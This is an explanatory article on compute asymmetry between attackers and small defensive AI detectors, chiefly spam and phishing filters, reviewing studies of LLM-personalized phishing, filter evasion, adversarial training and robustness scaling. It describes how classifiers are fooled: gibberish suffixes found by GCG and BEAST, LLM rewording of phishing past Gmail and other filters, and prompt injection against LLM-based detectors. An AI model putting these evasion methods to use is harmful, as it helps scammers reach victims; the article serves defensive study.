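# Compute asymmetry between attackers and resource-limited defensive AI models

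## The argument that defenders with small budgets must lose

Compute asymmetry is the difference between the computing power an attacker puts into one attack and the computing power a defender can put into judging it. For example, an email scammer asks a large language model for a message to a particular employee, asks for revisions until it looks right, then sends it. The employee's mail provider checks the message with a far smaller model and must deliver or block it almost immediately. Similar contests take place over files on a laptop, phone calls, web pages, card payments and the prompts that people type into chatbots. According to a simple argument that seems hard to resist at first, the defender must lose such contests, and lose them more often as computing gets cheaper for everybody.

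Attackers can already cheaply personalize phishing, messages that trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) built an automated system and tested it on the staff of a German university, as part of the university's own anti-phishing training. Given only a person's email address, the program ran a web search and took the first five results. A language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) extracted facts about the person. A 14-billion-parameter model turned them into a short profile, and another of that size chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. The process took about 45 seconds per person on one graphics processor and cost less than three cents. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with roughly 4% for generic phishing.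 The university's commercial spam filter flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails it was tested on.

That is a bad result for the filter, but it isn't quite evidence about compute, because the experiment used only one filter and cannot show whether a larger one would have caught more. The attacker's models were modest too, and a human expert who spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients, without a model, got 24% of them to click. Czybik and colleagues also point out that the sender names could have exposed the whole campaign.

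### Detectors and evasion

A detector is a model that labels an item as malicious or harmless. It can miss an attack or flag a harmless item, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Training compute is used once, while the model learns from examples, and running compute is used again for every item. A defender can therefore spread one large training run over billions of decisions that each take little compute. The per-decision budget is the time, energy, money and data that the defender may use on a single item.

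Evasion means changing a malicious item so that it gets past a detector but still works. A scammer can reword an email in any way that still leads the victim to the fake login page. The idea is older than language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004.

The difficulty of evading a detector depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals and calculate which change to an input will most lower its maliciousness score. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to search by trial and error. Some attackers have intermediate access, such as knowing the model's design but not its learned parameters. A detector's adversarial robustness is how well it classifies inputs chosen to fool it. Developers usually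 improve robustness through adversarial training, in which they attack the model, add the successful attacks to the training data with correct labels, and repeat. NIST counts this among the most promising defences but notes that it tends to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Defenders often chain detectors into a cascade. The first detector uses little compute and checks every item, then passes uncertain ones to a detector that uses more compute, or to a person.

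### What latency, battery life and privacy take away

A limit on latency, the delay between an item's arrival and the verdict, restricts how much computation a defender can use on each item. A bigger model needs more operations for every word, and a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of words before it answers. Nor can the defender wait an hour to see whether other people report the same message. An attacker can also increase the delay directly. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes inputs that look harmless and are of ordinary size but make a model do far more work than usual, so they get past safeguards that count requests or measure their size. A defender with a strict time limit must then either let through or hold up any item that exceeds it, and both options are undesirable.

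"Battery life" here means all the limited resources of a phone or laptop, including memory and processor time. These limits restrict the size of the model it can run, so developers typically train a model on larger machines and compress it until it fits. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers on the security of such models, lists the drawbacks as limits on the type and complexity of model that a device can run, and more maintenance.

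Protecting privacy deprives defenders of data and feedback. Rules in health care and finance often stop a company from sending personal data to outside servers, and many people would rather not have their messages processed on someone else's computer. Running the detector on the device solves this, but if nothing leaves the device, the provider never learns which messages the detector got wrong and cannot train on them. Nor can it notice that ten thousand other people got the same message that morning. Attackers can also put the detector on their own phones, where they can try to extract it and can test drafts against it unobserved. Roughly a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern adversarial attacks on the device's model, but they found no paper on defending against them. Their review covers only work on devices, and general methods such as adversarial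 training have a separate literature, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

Few defenders face all of these limits in full. A mail provider has mains electricity and can often read the mail, but it has to process enormous volumes quickly. A scam detector that monitors a phone call has minutes to work, but it runs on a battery and may not be allowed to send the conversation off the device.

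### Five premises

The general claim that AI favours attackers has several roots, which *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) collects. An attacker needs one success, while the defender must stop everything. Failed attempts cost the attacker little. Repairs reach vulnerable machines slowly, and the defender has to keep the service running in the meantime. The narrower argument about compute borrows from this and adds the limits on the per-decision budget. It has five premises:

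1. Attackers can prepare one attack for as long as they like.
2. Defenders have a small, fixed budget for each decision.
3. Less compute per decision makes a detector easier to fool.
4. Attackers can learn what gets through.
5. Defenders cannot pass hard items to a larger model or use other evidence.

The conclusion is that attackers gain as both sides get more compute.

The assumption that an attacker can prepare without limit is reasonable for writing a text, but less so for running a whole crime. In romance-baiting scams, a stranger builds an online relationship with the victim and then exploits it for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) found that about 87% of the workforce in such operations handled repetitive, scripted text conversations, which a language model could take over. Yet interviews from late 2024 into 2025 showed criminals using models for parts of the job and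 produced no reports of a fully automated scam. The paper predicts full automation as prices fall. Even then, an attacker will stop refining a scam when another hour of work costs more than it is likely to bring in.

There is better evidence that attackers can learn what gets through. SpamGPT, a criminal kit that TechRadar described, sends test messages and reports whether each one landed in the inbox or the spam folder. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a newer kit, priced at $6,000, that tests scam emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites the blocked ones. In research settings, according to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. A criminal who has a copy of the filter can easily run a thousand queries, but it is harder to send a thousand test emails through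 a provider that watches for such behaviour. A criminal without a copy can instead train a substitute model and develop an attack on it, which often works on the real filter too.

Real attackers may not need compute-intensive methods. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. If that is typical, the attacker's advantage is real but owes little to compute. It may not be typical, because the sample excluded any page that a more sophisticated attack had caused the detector to classify as harmless.

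The same case counts against the idea that defenders cannot pass on hard items, because that detector sent its uncertain pages to human analysts. In the German phishing experiment, the text of the emails looked innocent, but the sender names provided other evidence. The assumption that a defender must judge alone, and from content alone, fits an offline phone fairly well but a large mail provider poorly.

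Experiments are needed to determine whether less compute makes a detector easier to fool, and they should use messages designed to fool it. A larger model may make fewer mistakes on everyday mail without being any harder to fool on purpose. NIST describes an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so a good score on ordinary messages is weak evidence of how a detector will handle adversarial ones. Training also affects the comparison, since a small model with a lot of adversarial training might be harder to fool than a large one with none.

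Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. The premises describe who is ahead with the compute each side uses today, while the conclusion is about what happens when both sides use more. That depends on how quickly each side gains from extra compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) makes this measurable through the attack success rate, the share of items that a detector judged correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. In the paper's experiments, the rate rose when both sides doubled their compute, though the trend across model sizes suggested that this might reverse for much larger models.

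The maxim that an attacker needs only one success also supports this argument less than people tend to assume. *Cybersecurity AI* reports a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended identical targets for 15 minutes. Under strict criteria, which required defenders to keep the service available, the difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' success rate at breaking in was not statistically significant. This does not show that the sides were equal. The contest also gave both sides the same amount of time, while a mail filter gets less time than an attacker.

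Defence may seem hopeless partly because of how researchers work. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited by 16 review articles and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The difference in standards of proof matters more than the difference in numbers. A researcher can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang argues that this makes threats look more severe than they are in practice.

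### Compute per message and compute in total

An invented example gives a feel for the sizes involved. When a language model reads or writes one token (a word or a piece of a word), it uses each of its parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition. Running it therefore costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Take a filter with 10 million parameters that reads a message of 500 tokens, and an attacker whose model has 100 billion parameters and writes ten drafts of that length:

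- Filter: 2 × 10⁷ parameters × 500 tokens = 10¹⁰ FLOPs
- Attacker: 2 × 10¹¹ parameters × 5,000 tokens = 10¹⁵ FLOPs

The attacker uses 100,000 times as much compute on this message as the filter does. The attacker's figure is high for current practice but not absurd. In the German experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model read up to five web pages per person, each cut off at 4,096 tokens. By the same rule, that step alone required up to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

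If the provider judges 10¹⁰ messages a day at 10¹⁰ FLOPs each, it uses 10²⁰ FLOPs, as much as an attacker would use to prepare 100,000 such lures. The defender in this example has a large total budget but little compute for each message, because it has to read everything, including the harmless mail, while the attacker uses compute only on attacks. Matching the attacker's effort on every message would take 10²⁵ FLOPs a day, 100,000 times what the provider uses now. Matching it on only the 100,000 most doubtful messages would take another 10²⁰ FLOPs, which would just double the provider's daily compute. The defense therefore depends heavily on whether a cascade can find the right messages.

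The attacker can save compute too, by sending one lure to a thousand people. This reduces the compute to 10¹² FLOPs per recipient, but it also gives the provider a thousand copies to compare. Avoiding that clue is part of the benefit of generating a fresh message for every victim.

These figures don't show who wins, because an operation used to write a scam may not be worth the same as one used to recognise it. The offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend relative to the defender to reach a given chance of success, depends on the relative value of these operations. Formal models try to estimate that value, which can't be determined by counting FLOPs.

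### The false-alarm limit

Defenders have another difficulty, which would remain if compute were free. Attacks are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless items can bury the true alarms under false ones. Suppose that 1 card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of fraud with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest payments, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are true. In general, if *b* is the share of items that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

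share of alarms that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Catching more fraud hardly changes this. If a detector caught every fraudulent payment at the same false positive rate, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. To make half the alarms correct while catching 90% of fraud, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* similarly argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of systems that detect intruders in computer networks, and that the rate they need may in some cases be unattainably low.

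The defender cannot simply tolerate the false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A university lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, adds that people switch off or ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Defenders therefore set a high threshold for alarms, which helps the attacker, who only has to make a malicious item look somewhat ordinary rather than wholly innocent.

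More compute helps with this only when it lets the detector distinguish the two kinds of item better, which it sometimes will. But if a thief buys the same groceries in the same shop for the same sum as the cardholder would, the payment record contains nothing that distinguishes them, and even a model a thousand times larger couldn't tell them apart from that record. The defender then needs more evidence, such as the cardholder's answer to a text message.

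## Email spam and phishing filters

Before reading a message, an email provider can check the address of the machine delivering it against a blocklist of addresses that have recently sent spam. In 2008, one such list held four to six million addresses at a time, according to *Spamalytics*, a study of how spammers make money (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008). Refusing a listed machine takes only one lookup. The provider can also authenticate the sender. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send mail in its name and signs its messages cryptographically, so a scammer cannot easily send mail from the bank's own domain. But anyone can register a similar-looking domain and set up authentication for it.

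Messages that pass these checks go on to others that take more compute. The provider examines where the links lead, and a text model scores the wording. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes how one company that filters mail for businesses weighs the text model's score, the sender's reputation, the behaviour of the links and the history of earlier mail, then delivers, quarantines or blocks the message. Customers report phishing emails that got through, and analysts use them to update the models. These reports arrive late and cover only the misses that somebody noticed.

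A provider can also remove a message after delivering it, which gives it much more time to decide than it had before delivery. Cloudflare offers a tool that scans mail already in people's inboxes. In the online-pharmacy spam that Kanich and colleagues tracked, only about 10% of visitors clicked straight away. Most came within a day, and about 10% took between a week and a month. A slow model that took ten minutes to reach a verdict would have finished before many of them clicked. People may click faster on a phishing email about an urgent work matter, but the premise that defenders have a small, fixed budget for each decision is too strong for email.

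### The price of reading every message

Suppose the provider in the earlier example, with its 10¹⁰ messages a day of 500 tokens each, rents AI processors that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for $2 an hour. These are round assumptions, but they show how the cost grows with the size of the text model:

| Parameters in the text model | FLOPs per message | Processors needed | Cost per million messages |
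|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10¹⁰ | 3 | about 1 cent |
| 72 billion | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 21,000 | $100 |

Running the bigger model on every message would cost $1 million a day. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers paid less than $80 per million messages, so the provider would pay more to scan a spam email than the spammer paid to send it. The provider would also have to pay to scan all the legitimate mail. Using the bigger model on only the most doubtful 1% of messages would cost about $10,000 a day, which a large provider could easily afford.

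Filters can also save compute by reading less of each message, but this is risky. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, built spam filters from two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, and let them read only 32 tokens of each message. They attacked a different, simpler classifier to find words that would make spam look legitimate, then added those words to the spam. Placing the words at the beginning could raise the miss rate to 100%. The 32-token limit probably explains much of this, because an attacker needs hardly any compute to add a preamble long enough to push the spam itself past the limit.

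### Google's RETVec

A text model works on numbers, so a component called a vectorizer first converts the text. SentencePiece, a common one, splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each piece. Spammers exploit this by misspelling words, swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets or inserting invisible characters. A person can still read "invoice", but the vectorizer produces a sequence of pieces that was rare in the model's training data. The lookup table is also large. With 32,000 pieces and 256 numbers for each, it holds about 8 million parameters.

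*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Google for converting words into vectors without a vocabulary. It writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters per word, which makes 384 digits. A small network with 230,000 parameters then compresses these into a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages and on copies damaged by deleting, inserting, replacing and transposing characters. Training moved the vectors for versions of the same word closer together and those for different words further apart. A misspelled word therefore reaches the main model in nearly the same form as the correct one.

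The researchers then took a model from Google's spam filter, replaced SentencePiece with RETVec and changed nothing else. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed, and its serving latency fell by 30%. The share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, which implies that the old version missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one 0.8%. Google (2023) reported the same 38% detection figure for RETVec in Gmail, along with a 19.4% drop in the false positive rate and an 83% drop in the model's use of Google's AI chips. The drop in chip use was probably so large because RETVec also let the company shrink the main model. On ordinary processors, RETVec used more than four times as much total processor time as SentencePiece, though it finished sooner by spreading the work over more cores.

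Gmail's filter became harder to fool while using less compute, which counts against the premise that less compute per decision makes a detector easier to fool. When the researchers tried more elaborate networks inside RETVec, accuracy on a set of product reviews fell slightly, from 92.9% to between 92.5% and 92.8%. But Gmail's improvement came from better design, and a provider could put the same vectorizer into a larger model, which might be even harder to fool. Howe and colleagues tested the effect of compute more directly by varying the size of spam classifiers.

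RETVec also leaves models vulnerable to many attacks. On a news-sorting task, attacks that altered characters succeeded 71% of the time against a small model with SentencePiece and 45% of the time against the same model with RETVec. RETVec helps only against altered spelling, so it offers no protection when an attacker uses a language model to reword a whole email in flawless English.

### Phishing emails reworded by a language model

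*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured how such rewording affects filters. The researchers took 600 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, mostly short messages with fake links, and 400 from a collection of "Nigerian" frauds, which promise large sums of money. They added equal numbers of legitimate emails. They then prompted GPT-4o to reword the phishing emails, keeping the original request but dropping urgent language, deadlines and sums of money, and greeting the recipient properly. A second version of the prompt also included three examples of successful rewording.

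The paper tested Gmail's spam filter, the commercial filter Proofpoint, the free filter SpamAssassin and three simple classifiers that judge an email by the words in it. The table shows the percentage of phishing emails each one missed. The percentages come from the paper's raw counts, because its published detection rates mix up the phishing and legitimate emails.

| Detector | Nazario: original | Reworded | Reworded with examples | Nigerian: original | Reworded | Reworded with examples |
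|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8 | 6.8 | 19.5 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| Proofpoint | 1.3 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 5.5 | 13.7 | 30.3 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Support vector machine | 7.5 | 11.2 | 29.8 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| Logistic regression | 5.2 | 14.2 | 23.3 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 18.3 |

Gmail's miss rate on the Nazario emails rose more than tenfold, and every other detector got worse too. Using a large language model as the detector did not reliably solve the problem. On the Nigerian emails reworded with examples, GPT-4o missed 35 of 400 and Google's Gemini 1.5 missed 89, while Proofpoint missed 24. Llama 3 let one reworded email through on the grounds that it created no urgency, even though its explanation mentioned that the sender's address looked wrong.

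The study used GPT-4o to change only the subject and body of the emails, and did not vary the sender's reputation, the authentication or the links. To test Gmail, the researchers sent the emails to accounts they had set up, presumably from addresses with no record of abuse, so Gmail had less evidence against them than it would in a real campaign. Gmail also sent 27 of the 600 legitimate Nazario emails to spam. This false-positive rate of 4.5% is far above the 0.80% at which Google tested RETVec, and suggests that the set-up did not much resemble ordinary mail. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much phishing reaches Gmail users, though they are good evidence about how easily wording can mislead a filter.

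The simple classifiers recovered quickly when the researchers retrained them on a dataset that included reworded emails. The support vector machine's accuracy on reworded phishing rose from the low eighties to 94.4%, and the other two classifiers improved by more than 10%. This form of adversarial training takes very little compute, but the improvement may not last, since an attacker can change the prompt.

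### AI-written email since 2025

The language models in that study are now long out of date, and AI-written spam has become normal. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI had written 51% of the spam in the security company's data and 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Barracuda checked how often its AI-text detector raised false alarms by running it on emails that people had almost certainly written, because they predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Barracuda had caught all the spam and scams in the data, so the figures don't measure how much AI-written mail gets through, but they do show that fluent text is often not enough to get a message past a filter. According to Columbia Engineering, whose researchers worked on the Barracuda study, attackers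 mostly used AI to tidy up their language and kept their old strategies.

Rewording emails reduces newer models' accuracy less. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) used a language model to write six variants of each of 3,300 emails, then tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 23,100. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed level or rose by up to two points. Given only the subject and body, Qwen classified 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate and Gemini classified 33 as legitimate. Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut these numbers to 882 and 13. Gemini was stricter but raised more false alarms, flagging 398 legitimate emails as phishing from the text alone, against Qwen's 29. The added information cut Gemini's false alarms to 215. Links in real emails may improve detection less,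 because a language model invented most of the links in the dataset under a rule that phishing emails must use fake or look-alike domains.

Unlike a word-counting classifier, a large model can also treat text in an email as instructions, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could detect phishing with over 90% accuracy but were vulnerable to this attack.

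Reports of high accuracy from classifiers that use little compute should be read with some care. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) corrected spelling and split run-together words before classification, and reached 94.26% accuracy on emails from a later period than the training data. But 83% of the test emails were legitimate, so a filter that passed every email would have scored 83%. The legitimate emails also dated from 2001 and 2002 and the phishing emails from 2015 onwards, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell old emails from new ones. Teesside University describes a classifier that reached 96% by analysing writing style, but the test had only 63 emails, and one of the main clues was urgent language, which GPT-4o removed in the experiment by Afane and colleagues.

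In the field test by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial filter missed nearly all the phishing emails. This result is harder to dismiss because the filter had access to more than the text. Still, the emails came from a phishing-training platform and linked to a harmless page, so a blocklist would have been unlikely to stop them. The click rates come from a separate campaign in which the university had set its filter to let the emails through.

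Cloudflare gets some of the benefit of large models without running them on every decision. Language models label unwanted emails by type in the background. When the labels showed that fake sales offers were a common kind of phishing, the company collected examples and used them to train a small, specialised model that does the live scoring. Customers reported an average of 965 missed emails of this kind a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 in the fourth, and Cloudflare says the number fell by two-thirds in early 2026. There was no comparison group, so some of the drop could be due to attackers sending fewer such emails or customers reporting fewer of them. But the method makes economic sense, because the expensive model's work on one email can improve the verdict on millions of later ones.

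### What spammers earn

An attacker's incentive to evade a filter depends on how much a delivered message is worth. Kanich and colleagues measured this in 2008 by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed its orders and changed the links in some of the spam to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. About 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails.

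At $80 per million emails, sending that spam would have cost about $28,000, or $1,000 per sale. The sales were worth far less. Buytaert's *Spamalytics: how spammers make money* cites the research's estimate that a big spam network took in more than $3.5 million a year. The experiment covered roughly 1.5% of Storm's output, according to slides on *Spamalytics*, and the pharmacy campaign lasted 19 days. At that rate, the 28 sales scale up to about 36,000 a year, worth around $100 each. Anyone who paid the market price for sending would have lost heavily, so the business suited only people who could send for much less, such as the network's operators.

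A spammer needs a steady stream of sales, and a filter that cuts the share of spam it lets through from 2% to 1% halves the spammer's income from the same effort. The maxim that an attacker needs only one success therefore fits spam badly.

A seller who advertises through spam can reword an email in seconds, but also needs a bank to collect the money, and finding a new bank takes much longer. Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and followed the payments. They reported in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that a handful of banks handled the payments for about 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer.

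### Charging senders in compute

Bulk spam depends on cheap sending, so Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that each email carry the solution to a puzzle that takes a while to solve and almost no time to check. The best-known version is Adam Back's Hashcash. The sender makes a string from the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, then computes its cryptographic hash, a scrambled output that nobody can predict without doing the computation. The sender keeps changing the arbitrary number until the hash begins with, say, 20 zeros in binary. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so this takes about a million tries on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The recipient checks the answer with a single hash. This would reverse the compute asymmetry, because the attacker would have to do far more computation for each message than the defender.

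Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They used estimates of world email traffic to work out that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

A spammer who buys computers pays about $1 a day for each one, including hardware, electricity and connection, and wants to make $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had at times paid 0.1 cents per email, so each machine must send 2,000 emails a day to earn $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so requiring a 43.2-second puzzle for each email limits a machine to 2,000 a day, which is 33 times what an honest user's computer sends on average. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even with the puzzles that depend least on hardware, the fastest machines were about four times as fast as the slowest. A puzzle that limits the fastest machines to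 2,000 emails a day would therefore limit the slowest to about 500, or about 8 times the honest average.

Spammers can also hijack computers to solve the puzzles at almost no expense to themselves. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and a target of one spam email for every hundred legitimate ones. With 2.5 × 10¹⁰ legitimate emails a day, that target allows 2.5 × 10⁸ spam emails, or 250 per machine. The puzzle must then take 86,400 / 250 ≈ 346 seconds, and the margin over the average honest sender shrinks to a factor of about 4.

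Many honest senders send far more email than average. In data from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that 1.56% of machines sent more than 250 emails a day. More machines exceeded the equivalent hourly rate, because people send mail in bursts rather than all night as a spammer's machine does. About 13% sent more than 11 emails in an hour, faster than a 346-second puzzle allows. Some of these were mailing lists that the scheme would exempt, but the rest would have had to wait to send ordinary mail.

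Later proposals tried to spare honest senders the computation. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring the puzzle only for mail that a filter suspects. Adam Back replied to Laurie and Clayton that he used Hashcash to reduce false positives, without requiring it from anyone. Both ideas are more practical than requiring a puzzle for every email, but under Gardner-Stephen's, a phishing email with innocent-looking wording would not trigger the puzzle.

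### What cheap AI-written text changes

Personalised text is hardly worth its cost for the kind of spam that Storm sent. At the 3 cents per email that Czybik and colleagues paid, 12.4 million emails would cost about $370,000. To break even on a $100 sale, personalisation would have to raise the response rate nearly four-thousandfold. Personalisation makes more financial sense for phishing aimed at one organisation, where the number of targets is limited and a single password may be valuable. In the university experiment, 100 personalised emails cost $3 and drew about six more clicks than generic ones would, so each extra click cost about 50 cents.

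Compute postage would hardly affect such an attacker. At Laurie and Clayton's price of $1 per machine per day, a 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents. That would raise the cost of a personalised email by 13% and the cost of an extra click from about 49 to 56 cents. For the pharmacy spam, the same postage would come to about $50,000 per sale if the spammer pays for the machines. The puzzle works best against attackers who use almost no compute per message, but the argument about compute asymmetry concerns a different group of attackers.

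More spending does not always get the attacker more clicks, either. People with the most public information about them clicked on the personalised emails about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which may have made the emails less convincing. The human expert's 24% click rate suggests that better models could write considerably more effective emails from the same web pages.

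Spammers varied their text between recipients long before they had language models. The Storm botnet filled templates with words from lists so that no two emails were quite the same, and the webmail providers that Kanich and colleagues tested still filtered its campaigns well. A language model can vary the whole message, so comparing texts will probably become less useful. But the emails in a campaign still tend to share sending machines, domains and links. A provider can compare these across millions of mailboxes, while a filter on a phone has only one text message to check. To avoid that comparison, an attacker has to keep finding new domains and clean machines, which better writing does not make cheaper.

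## Attack compute against defense compute in a spam classifier

Gmail's gains from RETVec came from better design. To isolate the effect of compute, Howe and colleagues kept the design of a spam classifier fixed and varied its size, the amount of adversarial training and the effort behind each attack. They measured the attacker's and the defender's compute in FLOPs.

### Models, attacks and training

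Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of ten openly available language models that share one design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. To turn each model into a classifier, the researchers replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels. These classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used Alibaba's more capable Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on 20,000 labelled examples of a task, such as telling spam from legitimate email, judging whether a film review is positive, or choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. Before any attack, even the smallest model classified 98% of the emails in the spam task correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy explain little of the differences under attack.

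Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged message. The string is usually gibberish, such as one in the paper that begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The crudest attack, RandomToken, tries one set of ten random tokens after another until the classifier errs or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is much stronger but needs white-box access. At each step it uses the model's internals to shortlist promising single-token changes, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST needs only the model's output scores and builds a 25-token string one token at a time.

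In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training messages, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and the original data. They increased the attack from 8 GCG steps to 64 as training went on, because a partly trained model easily resists weak attacks. The defender's compute includes both the training and the search for attacks to train on.

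### The effects of size, attack effort and training

Making a model bigger did not reliably make it harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million, even though the bigger model uses over 50 times as much compute to read a message. Size didn't help the Qwen2.5 models on spam either, but it had some benefit across Pythia's whole range. Gleave (2024), one of the paper's co-authors, said in his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that attack success on spam fell from around 90% to 10% over a thousandfold increase in size, which he called "really quite inefficient".

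The attacker's returns were much more regular. If *p* is the attack success rate and *C* the attack compute, the results roughly follow

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *c* · *C*ᵐ

where *c* and *m* depend on the model and the task. With an illustrative *m* of 1, doubling the compute raises a 1% success rate to about 2%, but a 90% rate only to about 95%. An attacker who rarely succeeds therefore gains a lot, proportionally, from more compute.

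A small amount of adversarial training made Pythia spam classifiers much harder to fool. Before it, a GCG attack that used 0.0001% as much compute as pretraining, the model's initial training on general text, succeeded 50% of the time. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, only as much as ten such attacks, reduced the success rate to below 10%.

Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more FLOPs, because each example takes more compute to process. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this by reanalysing the experiment's public data under preregistered rules. To hold attack success on spam to 10% or less against 128 steps of GCG, a model ten times as large needed about 60% fewer examples and about four times the FLOPs. Pretraining compute grows tenfold over the same step, so defense compute fell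 as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters. These shares are far above 0.001%, probably because Canale's target was harder to meet.

Models of different sizes weren't all trained the same way, which may have inflated the compute figures for the small ones. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest 5, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale also looked at the four smallest sizes alone, which all had the same training schedule, but they provided too little data to settle the matter.

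The robustness gained by training against GCG carried over only partly to other attacks. It protected models of every size against the weaker BEAST attack. When the researchers moved the gibberish from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through, the large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The model size needed to handle this change depends on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handled it on spam but not on the harder task of comparing chatbot conversations. No model reliably resisted gibberish at the start of the message. This is a serious gap for an email filter because spammers choose where to put their text, and Tang and Li found that added words do the most damage at the start.

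Training against a weak attack was a poor substitute for training against a strong one. In Canale's reanalysis, no model trained on RandomToken reduced GCG's success rate to the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

### The exchange rate between attack and defense

The paper's main chart compares the two sides' spending on spam. For each Pythia model, it plots the compute *D* used for adversarial training against the compute *A* that GCG needs, per message, to reach a 2% success rate. Both scales are logarithmic and the points lie roughly along straight lines, so

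*A* = *k* · *D*ˢ

*k* sets the height of a model's line and *s* is its slope. If the slope were 1, a defender who doubled training compute would force attackers to double their attack compute. Every slope Howe and colleagues measured was below 1.

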